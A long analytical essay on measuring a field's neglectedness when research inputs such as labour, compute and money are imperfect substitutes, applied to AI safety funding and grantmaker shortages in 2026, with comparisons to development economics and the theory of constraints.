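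The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling both may not double progress, for instance if teams duplicate each other's work, so the third answer provides a baseline for judging the other two.

The answers may be hard to interpret, however. Suppose a company has a balanced mix and equal weights on the two inputs. The table gives the increase in effective resources from having more of only one of them:

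| σ | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 450% |
| 2 | 46% | 333% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A manager would have to tell a 46% gain from a 33% one to distinguish a σ of 2 from a σ of 0.5, and few people can forecast research that accurately. Asking about a tenfold increase would separate the two values much better, though managers have less experience with changes that large. The question about doubling is better suited to estimating how much a little more of each input would help at the current mix, which doesn't require knowing σ.

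People who model AI progress still have to choose a value for σ. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes that the tasks in AI research are complements and sets σ to 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from an earlier model of AI's economic effects, so the October 2026 paper is not new evidence that research tasks are complements. The paper also leaves out experimental compute, the input at issue in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

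The choice of σ can matter a great deal even among values below 1. If a field starts with a balanced mix of inputs and equal weights, unlimited amounts of one input can multiply its effective resources by at most 3 when σ is 0.61, but by about 30 when σ is 0.83. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* also gets a factor of about 30 for the pace of AI software progress. In Tadepalli's own model, though, uncertainty about σ makes little difference to the conclusion, because other uncertainties are larger.

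### Factories and universities

Tadepalli notes that growth models commonly use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which draw on economy-wide estimates for capital and labour. One prominent estimate, from Oberfield and Raval (2021), puts σ between 0.5 and 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites this range but warns that it concerns traditional capital rather than AI.

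The warning applies to research too. Capital in a factory means buildings and machines, and the output is a known product. A researcher short of equipment can sometimes choose a different question, which an assembly-line worker can't do. That suggests a higher σ for research. But some questions can only be answered with a particular instrument, and no amount of extra labour can replace it.

University research is closer to the work that most funders of neglected problems support, but it is harder to study because nobody sells discoveries at a market price and universities often allocate time and money without prices. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, addressed this by surveying 4,003 professors at major US research institutions about what they would give up for more of each input. For example, they asked how low a salary the professors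 would accept in return for an extra $250,000 or $1 million of guaranteed research funding over five years. Other questions involved removing the professors' administrative duties or adding 20 hours of duties a month.

The median professor would pay 10 cents for another dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administrative work, which suggests that an hour is worth $680 of funding. This probably overstates an hour's value to research, because professors may spend some of the freed time resting and much of the benefit from their research goes to other people. The choices were also hypothetical. Still, the method gives a rough exchange rate between time and funding where no market sets one.

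Bertolotti and colleagues estimate the weight on funding for each professor. They don't estimate σ, because they assume a Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is 1. About a fifth of the professors have a weight either above 0.6 or below 0.2. The average weight is highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences, but weights also vary a lot among people in the same narrow field. If two professors have the same mix of funding and time, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.2, funding is worth six times as much relative to time for the first as for the second. Because of this variation, a funder who knew σ exactly could still badly misjudge which input a project needed.

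Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that reallocating existing funding and administrative duties within broad fields could raise scientific output by about 160%. They regard this estimate as a plausible upper bound, and part of the gain comes from giving more to the most productive researchers. Even so, it would be risky to assume that academic fields have balanced their inputs as well as a cost-conscious company would.

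### What carries over to AI safety?

To see what is at stake, suppose that each estimate of σ applied to Field A, the example with nine times as much money as labour:

| Source | σ | Worth of $1 of labour, in money |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | $2.30 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | About 1 | About $9 |
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.5 to 0.7 | $23 to $81 |
| Whitfill and Wu, experiments | About 0 | No upper limit |

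Even the highest of these values is below 3.7, the level at which the ranking of Fields A and B reversed for someone looking for a job. At 2.58, the job-seeker does only about 1.2 times as much good in Field A as in Field B, so using the totals would cause a small error, though the error would be large at the lower values. None of the main estimates supports treating the inputs as perfect substitutes, but whether the error is large enough to matter depends on which estimate is right.

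The estimates for researchers and compute are most relevant to technical safety research, which needs similar skills and chips to other AI research. The unresolved question about full-size experiments applies there too. Safety researchers can often make up for a lack of compute with more careful work if the problem they are studying also appears in small models, but not if they are testing whether a safeguard works on the newest models. However, they can often use a model that a company has already trained, so the cost of their experiments need not rise as fast as the cost of training.

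However, σ for AI safety may not be exactly the same. The companies Whitfill and Wu studied were mostly trying to build more capable systems, and they spent on what they thought would help with that. Work on AI policy needs very little compute. A field that includes both experiments and policy work can also adapt more easily than a single project, by doing more of whichever needs less of the scarce input. The σ for AI safety as a whole could therefore be higher than for a typical safety experiment.

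A safety organisation can now use compute to run AI researchers as well as experiments. Compute for AI researchers may replace human labour quite easily even if compute for experiments does not, so a single σ for "researchers and compute" mixes two different relationships. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, though they consider this borderline for 2024. By 2026 it was clearly contributing some. Cunningham and colleagues report surveys in which technical workers put their productivity gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic, but they consider the magnitudes hard to interpret. They found no data on how much companies spend on compute for AI researchers.

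None of these studies includes public attention, which has its own column in the 80,000 Hours scoring table. The price-based method can't be used for attention, which has no market price. A survey like the one of professors might work better. It could ask campaigners how much of their budget they would give up for a given increase in active supporters, and how their answer would change if they had twice as many staff.

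## Which inputs are scarce in AI safety in 2026, and can money buy them?

We can't tell from the estimates of σ how badly a single total misleads people about AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. But a large enough imbalance between inputs matters at almost any σ, so it helps to know which inputs the field has plenty of and which it struggles to get.

### How much money is there?

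Funding has grown fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list from mid-2026, covers eleven funders. These five expected to give the most:

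| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Including the six smaller funders, the totals are roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses. For example, Longview's figure assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. Some money also appears twice, because one funder sometimes gives to another.

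Commitments also overstate what the field spends in a year, since many grants cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

The 80,000 Hours scoring table gives $550 million a neglectedness score of 4.5 and $1.8 billion a score of 3.5. By that measure, AI safety became one point less neglected in one year for both donors and job-seekers.

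### The Anthropic shares

Far more money may be on its way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money that depend on the shares:

| Source | Approximate value | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Founders can revoke the pledges, and can't sell most of the shares for up to a year |
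| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has announced no timetable for payouts |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at $95 a share | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |

The founders' pledges alone are about 60 times what the bulletin's eleven funders expected to give in 2026. But nobody has set aside a specific share of this money for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives helping workers harmed by AI as its main example of a use for the fund. Anthropic keeps most of its own safety research inside the company.

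As of 23 November, hardly any of this money had been given out. Canelakes reports an initial $500,000 for charities in the San Francisco area, which did not come from the fund, and no AI safety research grants paid for by the share offering. Anthropic had separately given $40 million that year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some shares will then go into donor-advised funds, accounts with no deadline for passing money on to charities. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI donors have reason to act quickly, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

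Coefficient Giving says the prospect of this money is one reason it is spending more now, so that organisations will be large enough to use new donations well when they come.

### Counting the people who give it away

People who think money is no longer the main shortage usually point to grantmakers, the staff who find, assess and recommend grants. lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, makes the case most directly. (The name is the forum handle of Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a team of AI grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.)

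The better sourced of two widely repeated figures is that three Coefficient Giving investigators assessed over $140 million of technical grants in 2025. It comes from *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025), a recruitment post by a member of that team. The post was written in November, so the $140 million was a forecast. Mendel expected the year's grants to exceed that amount, up from $40 million in 2024, and said the team had three investigators "right now". The team had tripled in size over the year, so it had fewer than three for much of 2025.

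The other figure is an estimate that 30 to 60 people in the world do serious AI safety grantmaking. Commenters under lukeprog's post trace it to Julian Hazell, who used to work on lukeprog's team. Hazell put it together in about 20 minutes in March 2026 and had low confidence in it. The estimate counts full-time-equivalent staff who investigate and recommend grants, and later writers added the word "serious". Including programme leaders and advisers raises it to between 70 and 90.

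The funder bulletin's staff numbers add up to 109, and not all of those people assess grants, so Hazell's range is at least the right order of magnitude. The figures give the following amounts per person:

| Group | Grants in a year | People | Grants per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical team, 2024 | $40 million | about 1 | $40 million |
| The same team, 2025 | $140 million | 3 at year-end | $47 million |
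| All funders, 2026, Hazell's narrow count | $1.8 billion | 30–60 | $30–60 million |
| All funders, 2026, Hazell's wide count | $1.8 billion | 70–90 | $20–26 million |
| All funders, 2026, all AI safety staff | $1.8 billion | 109 | $16 million |

If the technical team averaged two investigators over 2025, each handled about $70 million.

Researchers are harder to count. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on lukeprog's post, extrapolated from an earlier estimate that AI safety had about 1,400 full-time workers in May 2026. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that this was probably too low, because the earlier estimate missed some company staff and academics. 80,000 Hours counts each worker as $100,000, which gives 1,400 workers a neglectedness score of 5.7, more than two points above the score for money. 80,000 Hours uses the lower score, so its neglectedness score for AI safety is the one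 for money.

### Why money needs grantmakers

A grant takes a grantmaker's time as well as a donor's money. The grantmaker has to find the project, judge whether its leaders can carry it out and agree on a budget. Often the project doesn't exist yet. lukeprog's team increasingly starts by identifying a gap, such as the lack of a trusted scorecard for AI companies, then outlines an organisation to fill it and looks for a founder. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications.

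Mendel describes a grant that began when Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. Coefficient Giving presumably already had the other $990,000, but had no use for it until Mendel talked to Gross and Agrawal.

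Mendel also reports that as the team tripled, its grants roughly tripled too, with about the same spread of impact per dollar. We would expect this if staff had been the limit, but it isn't conclusive. Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending was growing anyway, so a larger budget could explain part of the rise.

lukeprog expects a newly hired grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Somebody would probably give it away later, so the new grantmaker shouldn't get credit for the whole amount.

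Suppose that a year's delay loses 10% of a grant's value and that a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year. Making $30 million of grants one year earlier is then worth $3 million, ten times the grantmaker's cost, so the shadow price of a dollar of grantmaker time is $10 of grant money. The 10% and the $300,000 are guesses, but the loss from delay would have to fall to 1% for the grantmaker to merely break even. If money keeps arriving faster than staff can handle it, the delay lasts longer than a year and the grantmaker is worth more.

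### What can hiring results show?

Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, explains the difference between a shortage of people and a shortage of money with two organisations. One has plenty of money but has searched for a year without finding anybody suitable to hire. The other can barely cover its costs and has turned away several good applicants.

Coefficient Giving looks like the first. According to lukeprog, it routinely hires fewer people than it wanted to, and it extended a deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied. When Mendel got an offer in 2024, no other candidate was still being considered.

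Yet a commenter under lukeprog's post quotes a rejection email from that same 2026 round, which put the number of applications at over 1,500, and concludes that the shortage was imaginary. There could still be a shortage despite that many applications if few of the people willing to do the job meet the employer's standard. But the employer sets that standard and could lower it. Mendel replies that seriously lowering it would do diffuse long-term harm, and lukeprog adds that managers' time is scarce too.

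So we can learn from hiring results that suitable people are scarce at a given salary and standard, but not how much good the best rejected applicant would have done, which is the marginal return that matters here. One commenter suggests letting more people start by making very small grants and promoting those who choose well. That would provide some evidence about that return, and it might also find a few grantmakers.

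Leaders' statements are more direct evidence about marginal returns. Coefficient Giving writes that staff time is "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact". Its leaders should know what holds it back, but the post also invites readers to apply for jobs. Aaron Scher, another of lukeprog's commenters, points out that almost everyone believes they need more capacity. Scher wants to see a production function relating applicants, funding and grantmakers before accepting that more grantmakers are the answer. If the field has lots of money and few strong projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

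Peter Favaloro, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave some support to this view. He agreed that a lack of technical grantmakers had held back its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent ones ready to fund. lukeprog accepts that founders are scarce but argues that grantmakers can find more of them by spending longer looking. If so, more grantmaker time can partly make up for a shortage of founders, though neither side has measured by how much.

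Rejected proposals show which input is scarce only if we know why the funder rejected them. By 2023, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had turned a surplus of funds into a shortage. Uncertainty about money affected roughly the bottom 40% of grants that met the Long-Term Future Fund's standard that year, according to the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. More money would have paid for grants that the fund already thought worthwhile. If a proposal fails because nobody has time to read it, that is evidence for hiring a reader rather than adding money for grants.

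### Organisations that still need money

Some AI safety groups say they could use more money now. The writer Scott Alexander, commenting on lukeprog's post, named five that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why they weren't fully funded if Coefficient Giving had so much money.

lukeprog gave four possible reasons, without discussing the particular groups:

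- A group may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from anyone else is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of its grants.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and nobody has had time to look again.
- It is waiting in the queue for a larger grant.

The last two are shortages of grantmaker time that look from the outside like shortages of money. The difference hardly matters to a donor who already trusts the group, because that donor can give without waiting for an investigation. The first reason means that a dollar from a new donor can be worth more than one from Coefficient Giving, so even money isn't quite a single input. The second suggests that the return to money has already fallen.

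Political work depends heavily on the source of its money. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Good Ventures, is a private foundation, and US law bars private foundations from funding election campaigns and severely limits their support for lobbying. Anthropic says its new fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political gifts either. An advocacy group could therefore be short of money in a field that has billions, and the $40 million for Public First Action was worth more to such groups than its share of the field's total suggests. Policy research faces fewer legal limits, and its scarce input again seems to be staff. lukeprog's team stopped taking open applications to spend the time creating new projects.

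Money can mostly buy compute. Coefficient Giving encourages groups it supports to ask for larger compute budgets, and Gross's first request was for compute. When a safety group outside the large AI companies lacks chips, the underlying shortage may therefore be of funding, or of grantmakers with time to approve it. These two examples don't show how much useful research goes undone for lack of compute. Money helps less when researchers need to test an unreleased model, because the company that owns it decides who gets access.

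Public attention seems likely to achieve more when policy staff or experts are ready to turn it into proposals. Coefficient Giving is building up its policy work in Washington while lukeprog's team develops a communications strategy, but neither offers evidence that the success of one effort depends on the other.

### How quickly can money buy people?

A funder with billions of dollars can pay to have more grantmakers and founders later, even if they are scarce today. Inputs generally replace each other more easily over longer periods, because people can change more of what they do. A funder whose budget doubles this month can do little except give larger grants to groups it already knows. Within a year, it can raise salaries and hire. Within five years, students can finish their training and new organisations can grow. The same two inputs can therefore have a σ near zero over a month and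 well above 1 over a decade.

Coefficient Giving has found short-term ways to use money in place of grantmaker time. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than its technical team gave to all recipients in 2025. As a result, each dollar gets less scrutiny. Quick approval also doesn't help the new institute hire staff any faster, and Coefficient Giving says organisations need "calendar time" to expand.

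Higher salaries can bring in people faster than training can, but raising them across a whole field is expensive. Suppose that 1,400 people work on AI safety for $200,000 each, and that paying everyone another $100,000 would attract 200 more. The raises would cost $140 million and the new salaries $60 million, so each additional person would cost $1 million, ten times the rate in the 80,000 Hours table. The field could afford this, but it would probably gain fewer than 200 people, because some would move from safety teams at AI companies.

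Training costs less but takes longer. MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety research, began in 2019 with a $250,000 grant and ran its first group, of five fellows, without permanent full-time staff. It now trains groups of about 100 several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. That is an impressive return on the first grant, but it took more than five years.

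Grantmakers have no well-developed talent pipeline, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and it is hard to get hired without both professional experience and a strong knowledge of AI safety. But lukeprog names four people who joined his team during or soon after university and moved large sums within 18 months. The number of experienced managers limits how many more people like them can be hired, and managers take longer to develop.

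The record doesn't suggest that the shortage of grantmakers will end quickly. *New roles on my team*, a recruitment post from the Open Philanthropy days, already described technical AI safety giving as far below where it should be. Archived staff lists suggest that Coefficient Giving's programme staff for global catastrophic risks roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. Its commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold in the two years to 2026. So money can buy grantmakers, but Coefficient Giving's supply of money has grown much faster than its staff.

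### Would prizes need fewer grantmakers?

A funder can also give money in ways that take less of a grantmaker's time. A prize pays whoever reaches a stated goal. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or subsidise its price, if somebody makes one that meets a specification. With either, the funder doesn't need to predict who will succeed.

An entry in a 2026 essay competition on managing the expected flood of donations proposed both for AI safety. It suggested a prize of at least $100 million, a commitment to subsidise tools such as systems for outside audits, and bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim. The author, who admits to having little experience of managing funds, relies mainly on successes in other fields:

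| Scheme | Money offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight, 1996–2004 | $10 million | One winner; 26 teams spent over $100 million |
| US military's contests for driverless cars, 2004 and 2005 | $1 million, then $2 million | Nobody finished the first course; five vehicles finished the second |
| Commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccines, from 2007 | $1.5 billion | Three vaccines and over 150 million children immunised by 2020 |

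The essay concedes that prizes can fail. The Google Lunar XPRIZE expired without a winner, and the judges of an XPRIZE for new kinds of food declined to award the grand prize. The author answers that even unsuccessful prizes attract people and investment, and some of the lunar teams later landed spacecraft on the Moon. But if a funder sets up a prize to use idle money and nobody wins, the prize money remains unspent.

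The spaceflight prize also attracted ten times its own value in spending by the teams. That is very useful to a funder with little money, but AI safety's large funders have plenty. Only one of the 26 teams won. If researchers are the scarce input, a prize can use up a great deal of their time to save a little of the grantmakers'. A prize makes more sense if it attracts people who would never otherwise have worked on AI safety. The driverless-car contests did this for their field, and two of the contestants later founded Google's self-driving project.

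The goal must also be easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a spacecraft reached space twice in two weeks, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system would remain safe after becoming much more capable. Writing a test that contestants can't pass with a trick would take a lot of expert time, often from the same people who now assess grants. The bounties for reproducing published results avoid most of this difficulty, but at $500,000 each, spending $1 billion would take 2,000 of them.

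That arithmetic also weakens the essay's example of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The essay contrasts Coefficient Giving's roughly $46 million per investigator with Y Combinator's standard investment of $500,000 per company. The first figure is per staff member and the second is per recipient, so the comparison doesn't show that Y Combinator needs less staff time per dollar. A few very large grants to groups with good records would probably save more grantmaker time.

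Purchase commitments look more promising where buyers can say exactly what they need, as they could with vaccines. But manufacturers already had suitable vaccines in late development when donors made the commitment, so the vaccine case is weaker evidence that commitments lead companies to develop new technologies. A commitment to buy security tools or audits would be closer to that case than a commitment to buy a solution to alignment.

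### The bottleneck changes with the date

The best-documented successes took 8 and 13 years, and Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If so, a remedy that works by 2035 may come too late. AI systems could ease the shortage of research labour sooner, but not necessarily the shortage of people whom donors trust to spend $50 million.

The timetable for the Anthropic shares is more definite. Most employees can sell by about May 2027, and the founders by November 2027. Somebody who becomes a grantmaker in January 2027 will have less than a year's experience when the founders can sell. By mid-2028 they will have about 18 months' experience, and lukeprog's quick learners would already have moved large sums by that stage. Hiring now could therefore help with much of this money, but a training programme that starts now and grows as slowly as MATS did would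 not reach full size until the 2030s.

By then money could be scarce again, since the founders can revoke their pledges and everything else depends on the share price. Students choosing a career in AI safety therefore have to guess what the field will lack in several years, whereas donors who trust one of Alexander's five organisations can give to it this week.

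## What can be used in place of one figure?

There are four main alternatives to a single neglectedness figure. One can report neglectedness for each input separately, combine the inputs in an index that allows for imperfect substitution, look for the bottleneck, or estimate directly what a particular grant or hire would achieve. These methods can give quite different advice about the same field.

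Suppose Field C develops tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. Each year it spends $10 million on 100 researchers at $100,000 each, $30 million on compute and $60 million on everything else ("other money"). Its labs want more researchers but can't find them at that salary. Field D is equally important and tractable, and has $15 million of each input, which pays for 150 researchers at the same salary. The totals are $100 million for C and $45 million for D. By the usual measure, D is 2.2 times as neglected, which would mean that extra resources of any kind should go to D.

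### A separate figure for each input

Neglectedness by input takes three steps. List the amount of each input in dollars, choose the weights and σ, and divide each input's share by its amount (the sᵢ/xᵢ formula derived earlier). With equal weights and logarithmic returns, the returns to another $1 million are:

| σ | C: researchers | C: compute | C: other money | D: any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
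| Infinite | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.0079 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.0056 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.0074 | 0.0019 | 0.022 |

Each person needs to read only the column for what they have to offer. Anyone with money or compute to give should choose Field D whatever the value of σ. A researcher should choose Field C if σ is below about 1.6, but estimates of σ for AI research run from about 0 to 2.58, so they don't settle the researcher's choice.

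When σ is close to 1, the return to an input is its weight divided by its amount. If the two fields have the same weights, the weights cancel out of the comparison. C has 100 researchers and the other field has 150, so one more researcher is worth 1.5 times as much in C. This comparison doesn't require guessing the weights or finding out how much compute either field has.

The main drawback is that this method no longer gives a single ranking of problems. An adviser who wants to publish a list of the most neglected problems would need a separate list for each input, and the lists would differ.

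### An index of effective resources

An index still gives one number per field. The analyst chooses weights and σ, then puts the amounts into the CES function to calculate effective resources, R. The next table uses the same data as before and multiplies R by three so that the top row matches the ordinary totals in millions of dollars.

| σ | Field C | Field D | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
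| Infinite | 100 | 45 | D |
| 2 | 89 | 45 | D |
| 1 | 79 | 45 | D |
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 | D |
| 0.25 | 43 | 45 | C |
| 0 | 30 | 45 | C |

The index is a good measure of how much a field has really grown. If donors doubled C's other money, C's total would rise by 60%, but with σ at 0.5 the index would rise by only 6%.

The index is a much worse guide to where people should go. The ranking reverses only when σ falls below about 0.28, but a researcher should already prefer C when σ is 1.6. This is because the index measures how much effective effort a field has, and therefore what one more unit of it is worth, but not how many units a newcomer adds. With σ at 0.5, another $1 million of researchers adds 4 units to C's index, while another $1 million of other money adds 0.11. In D, either would add 1. Dividing these additions by the index gives the returns in the earlier table, so anyone who uses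 the index to make a decision ends up calculating neglectedness by input anyway.

The index can be worse than the total when it is used alone. At a σ of 0.25, it ranks C as the more neglected field, but a donor who gave other money to C for that reason would do about 1/300 as much good as by giving it to D.

Both methods also depend on the weights. If the work needs $6 of other money and $3 of compute for every $1 spent on researchers, Field C has exactly the mix it needs and isn't short of anything.

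### Looking for the bottleneck

Development economists face the same difficulty with poor countries, which have too little of almost everything. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) suggest looking for the constraint that holds growth back most. Formally, each constraint has a multiplier, or shadow price, λ, which is the gain in welfare from relaxing it slightly, and they advise starting with the constraint with the largest λ.

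The most extreme shortage or the worst policy does not necessarily have the largest λ. In *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, Rodrik (2013) gives the example of a huge tax on the aircraft industry in a poor country. Abolishing the tax would change very little, because the country has hardly any aircraft industry. Similarly, a research field could have no lawyers and not need any.

Since nobody can observe λ, Hausmann and colleagues look for signs of it, especially high prices. Brazil and El Salvador both had low saving and little schooling in the 1990s, so anyone who only counted resources would have prescribed more of both for each country. But Brazil was paying very high interest rates and had borrowed abroad until it could barely borrow more, which suggests that investors wanted savings and couldn't get them. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries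 in 2001. When its emigrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment didn't rise. Extra schooling raised earnings a great deal in Brazil, but by less than the regional average in El Salvador. More saving and schooling would apparently not have helped El Salvador much, even though it had little of either.

This matters for neglectedness because a field with few researchers may be one that could use more but can't find them, or one that has no good use for more.

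The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, turned the approach into a routine. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* lists four tests, which also work for Field C if we invent some evidence:

| Test | Researchers | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price high? | Labs offer recruits $250,000 and still have vacancies | Labs pay the normal rental price |
| Does output change with supply? | A company closed a team, 20 of its staff joined the field, and the field finished more studies | A gift of $5 million in computing credits made no difference |
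| Do people go to great trouble to manage without it? | Labs hire consultants by the hour | No |
| Do activities that need a lot of it struggle? | Automated tests thrive, while studies that need expert judgment rarely start | No |

(MCC explains the last test with camels and hippos. If a place has camels and no hippos, it is probably short of water.)

On this evidence Field C lacks researchers, and we reached that conclusion without choosing σ or any weights. But the method needs detailed knowledge of the field, such as vacancies, pay and what happened after past changes in supply. It also diagnoses one field rather than giving it a score, so a researcher can't use it to decide whether C is a better choice than D.

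The method also may not find a clear answer very often. In *Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman complains that it seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost any issue can look like a major constraint in some context. MCC's record is somewhat better. Its table of results for 30 analyses has 100 entries in 14 categories, or a little over three per analysis. That is a much shorter list than a government would start with, but it still doesn't identify a single bottleneck.

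Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, agrees that the evidence rarely settles the matter. But when senior World Bank economists discuss South Africa in a course he teaches, he is surprised each year by how quickly they drop the constraints they usually suspect, such as poor governance and bad infrastructure, and concentrate on a few others. In his 2013 slides, he gives another benefit of the method, which is that it makes people state their assumptions. Anyone who recommends a policy must be presuming a particular constraint, and others can then ask for evidence of it.

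Money is especially easy to misdiagnose as the binding constraint. Drawing on more than a decade of practice, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that a shortage of finance is often harder to disprove than to prove, and that finance has often received more attention than it deserved relative to other inputs to production. In MCC's table, access to finance was a binding constraint in only 2 of the 30 analyses, compared with 16 for transport. A funder asking charities what they need should expect a similar bias, since nearly every charity can describe something it would do with a larger budget.

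### How strict are bottlenecks?

Factory managers use a stronger version of this idea, the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt popularised in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. In this theory, a system works only as fast as its slowest part, which amounts to assuming that σ is zero.

Rory Fenton describes applying this at a large nonprofit in Tanzania, where he managed 25 people who surveyed farmers. They completed eight major surveys a year, but he could analyse and write up only about three. He therefore forbade any new survey until he had finished the report from two surveys earlier. The number of surveys fell by two-thirds, and the staff sat idle for months at a time on full pay. The department then hired another analyst for 5% of its budget and simplified the reports. By his estimate, it produced "easily 50%" more of them.

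Some of that increase presumably came from the simpler reports rather than from the analyst. Still, spending 5% more on data collection would have produced no extra reports. It might even have produced fewer, because keeping the field staff busy took up Fenton's time. A CES function can't represent this, because its output never falls when an input increases. In reality an abundant input can use up a scarce one, for example if each new grant needs supervision from the same few managers.

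In a comment on the post, Vasco objected that increasing *any* input often increases output, although increasing the most limiting one may help much more. Fenton replied that this depends on how strictly one step follows another. He accepted that not every process is as linear as a car assembly line, but thought that in the linear parts, adding more of an input that isn't the bottleneck achieves nothing. Vasco explained that he had been thinking of inputs broader than car parts, such as people in specific roles.

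Fenton and Vasco don't really disagree, because they have different levels of detail in mind. Fenton's rule suits a single project, but people who compare problems usually look at a whole field, where Vasco's description seems more accurate.

If a bottleneck is treated as strict, picking the wrong one is expensive. Fenton's other example is a batch of vaccine that needed five special bottles. The only supplier would sell no fewer than 500, for $2,000, and finding five for $20 would take about two weeks. If the vaccine could earn $10 million a year, a two-week delay would cost about $400,000, so buying all 500 bottles looked like an excellent deal. In a footnote he admits that the project was waiting for regulatory approval, about two months away, so the bottles weren't the bottleneck and buying them early would have gained nothing.

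The Theory of Constraints Institute's *The Five Focusing Steps (POOGI)* treats such errors as less serious, on the grounds that managers can easily correct them. That may be true in a factory, where managers can see work piling up in front of a machine, but a student who spends four years training for a shortage that doesn't exist can correct the mistake less easily.

The institute's advice has five steps: find the constraint, make better use of it, adjust everything else to suit it, buy more of it only if that isn't enough, and then start again. Funders tend to go straight to buying more. In Field C, making better use of the constraint might mean hiring administrators. If researchers spend a fifth of their time on paperwork, this would produce more research from the same researchers.

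### The next bottleneck

The institute tells managers to start again because relieving one constraint exposes another. Hausmann and colleagues saw this in the Dominican Republic, which grew fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms and then had a banking crisis in 2002. They argue that growth raises the shadow prices of an economy's other constraints, in this case its weak institutions.

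How soon this happens in Field C depends on how many researchers arrive. The table sets σ at 0.5 and keeps the other inputs fixed:

| Researchers ($ million) | Index | Return to researchers | Return to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0.067 | 0.0074 |
| 30 | 108 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 129 | 0.0057 | 0.016 |

The first extra $20 million spent on researchers raises the index by 80%, but the next $20 million raises it by only 19%. Splitting the second $20 million equally between researchers and compute would raise it by 25%.

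One person choosing a job can ignore this, since a single hire barely changes the field. Somebody planning a programme to train 400 people has to consider it, because after about 116 of them have joined Field C, the next one would do more good in Field D.

A diagnosis relies on signals from the present or the past, so it identifies the current bottleneck better than the next one. *Diagnostics for industrialisation* (2022), a review of these methods from Oxford, therefore recommends combining growth diagnostics with broader and more forward-looking methods. For a field about to receive a lot of money, a simple way to look ahead is to do the calculation with both today's amounts and the expected ones.

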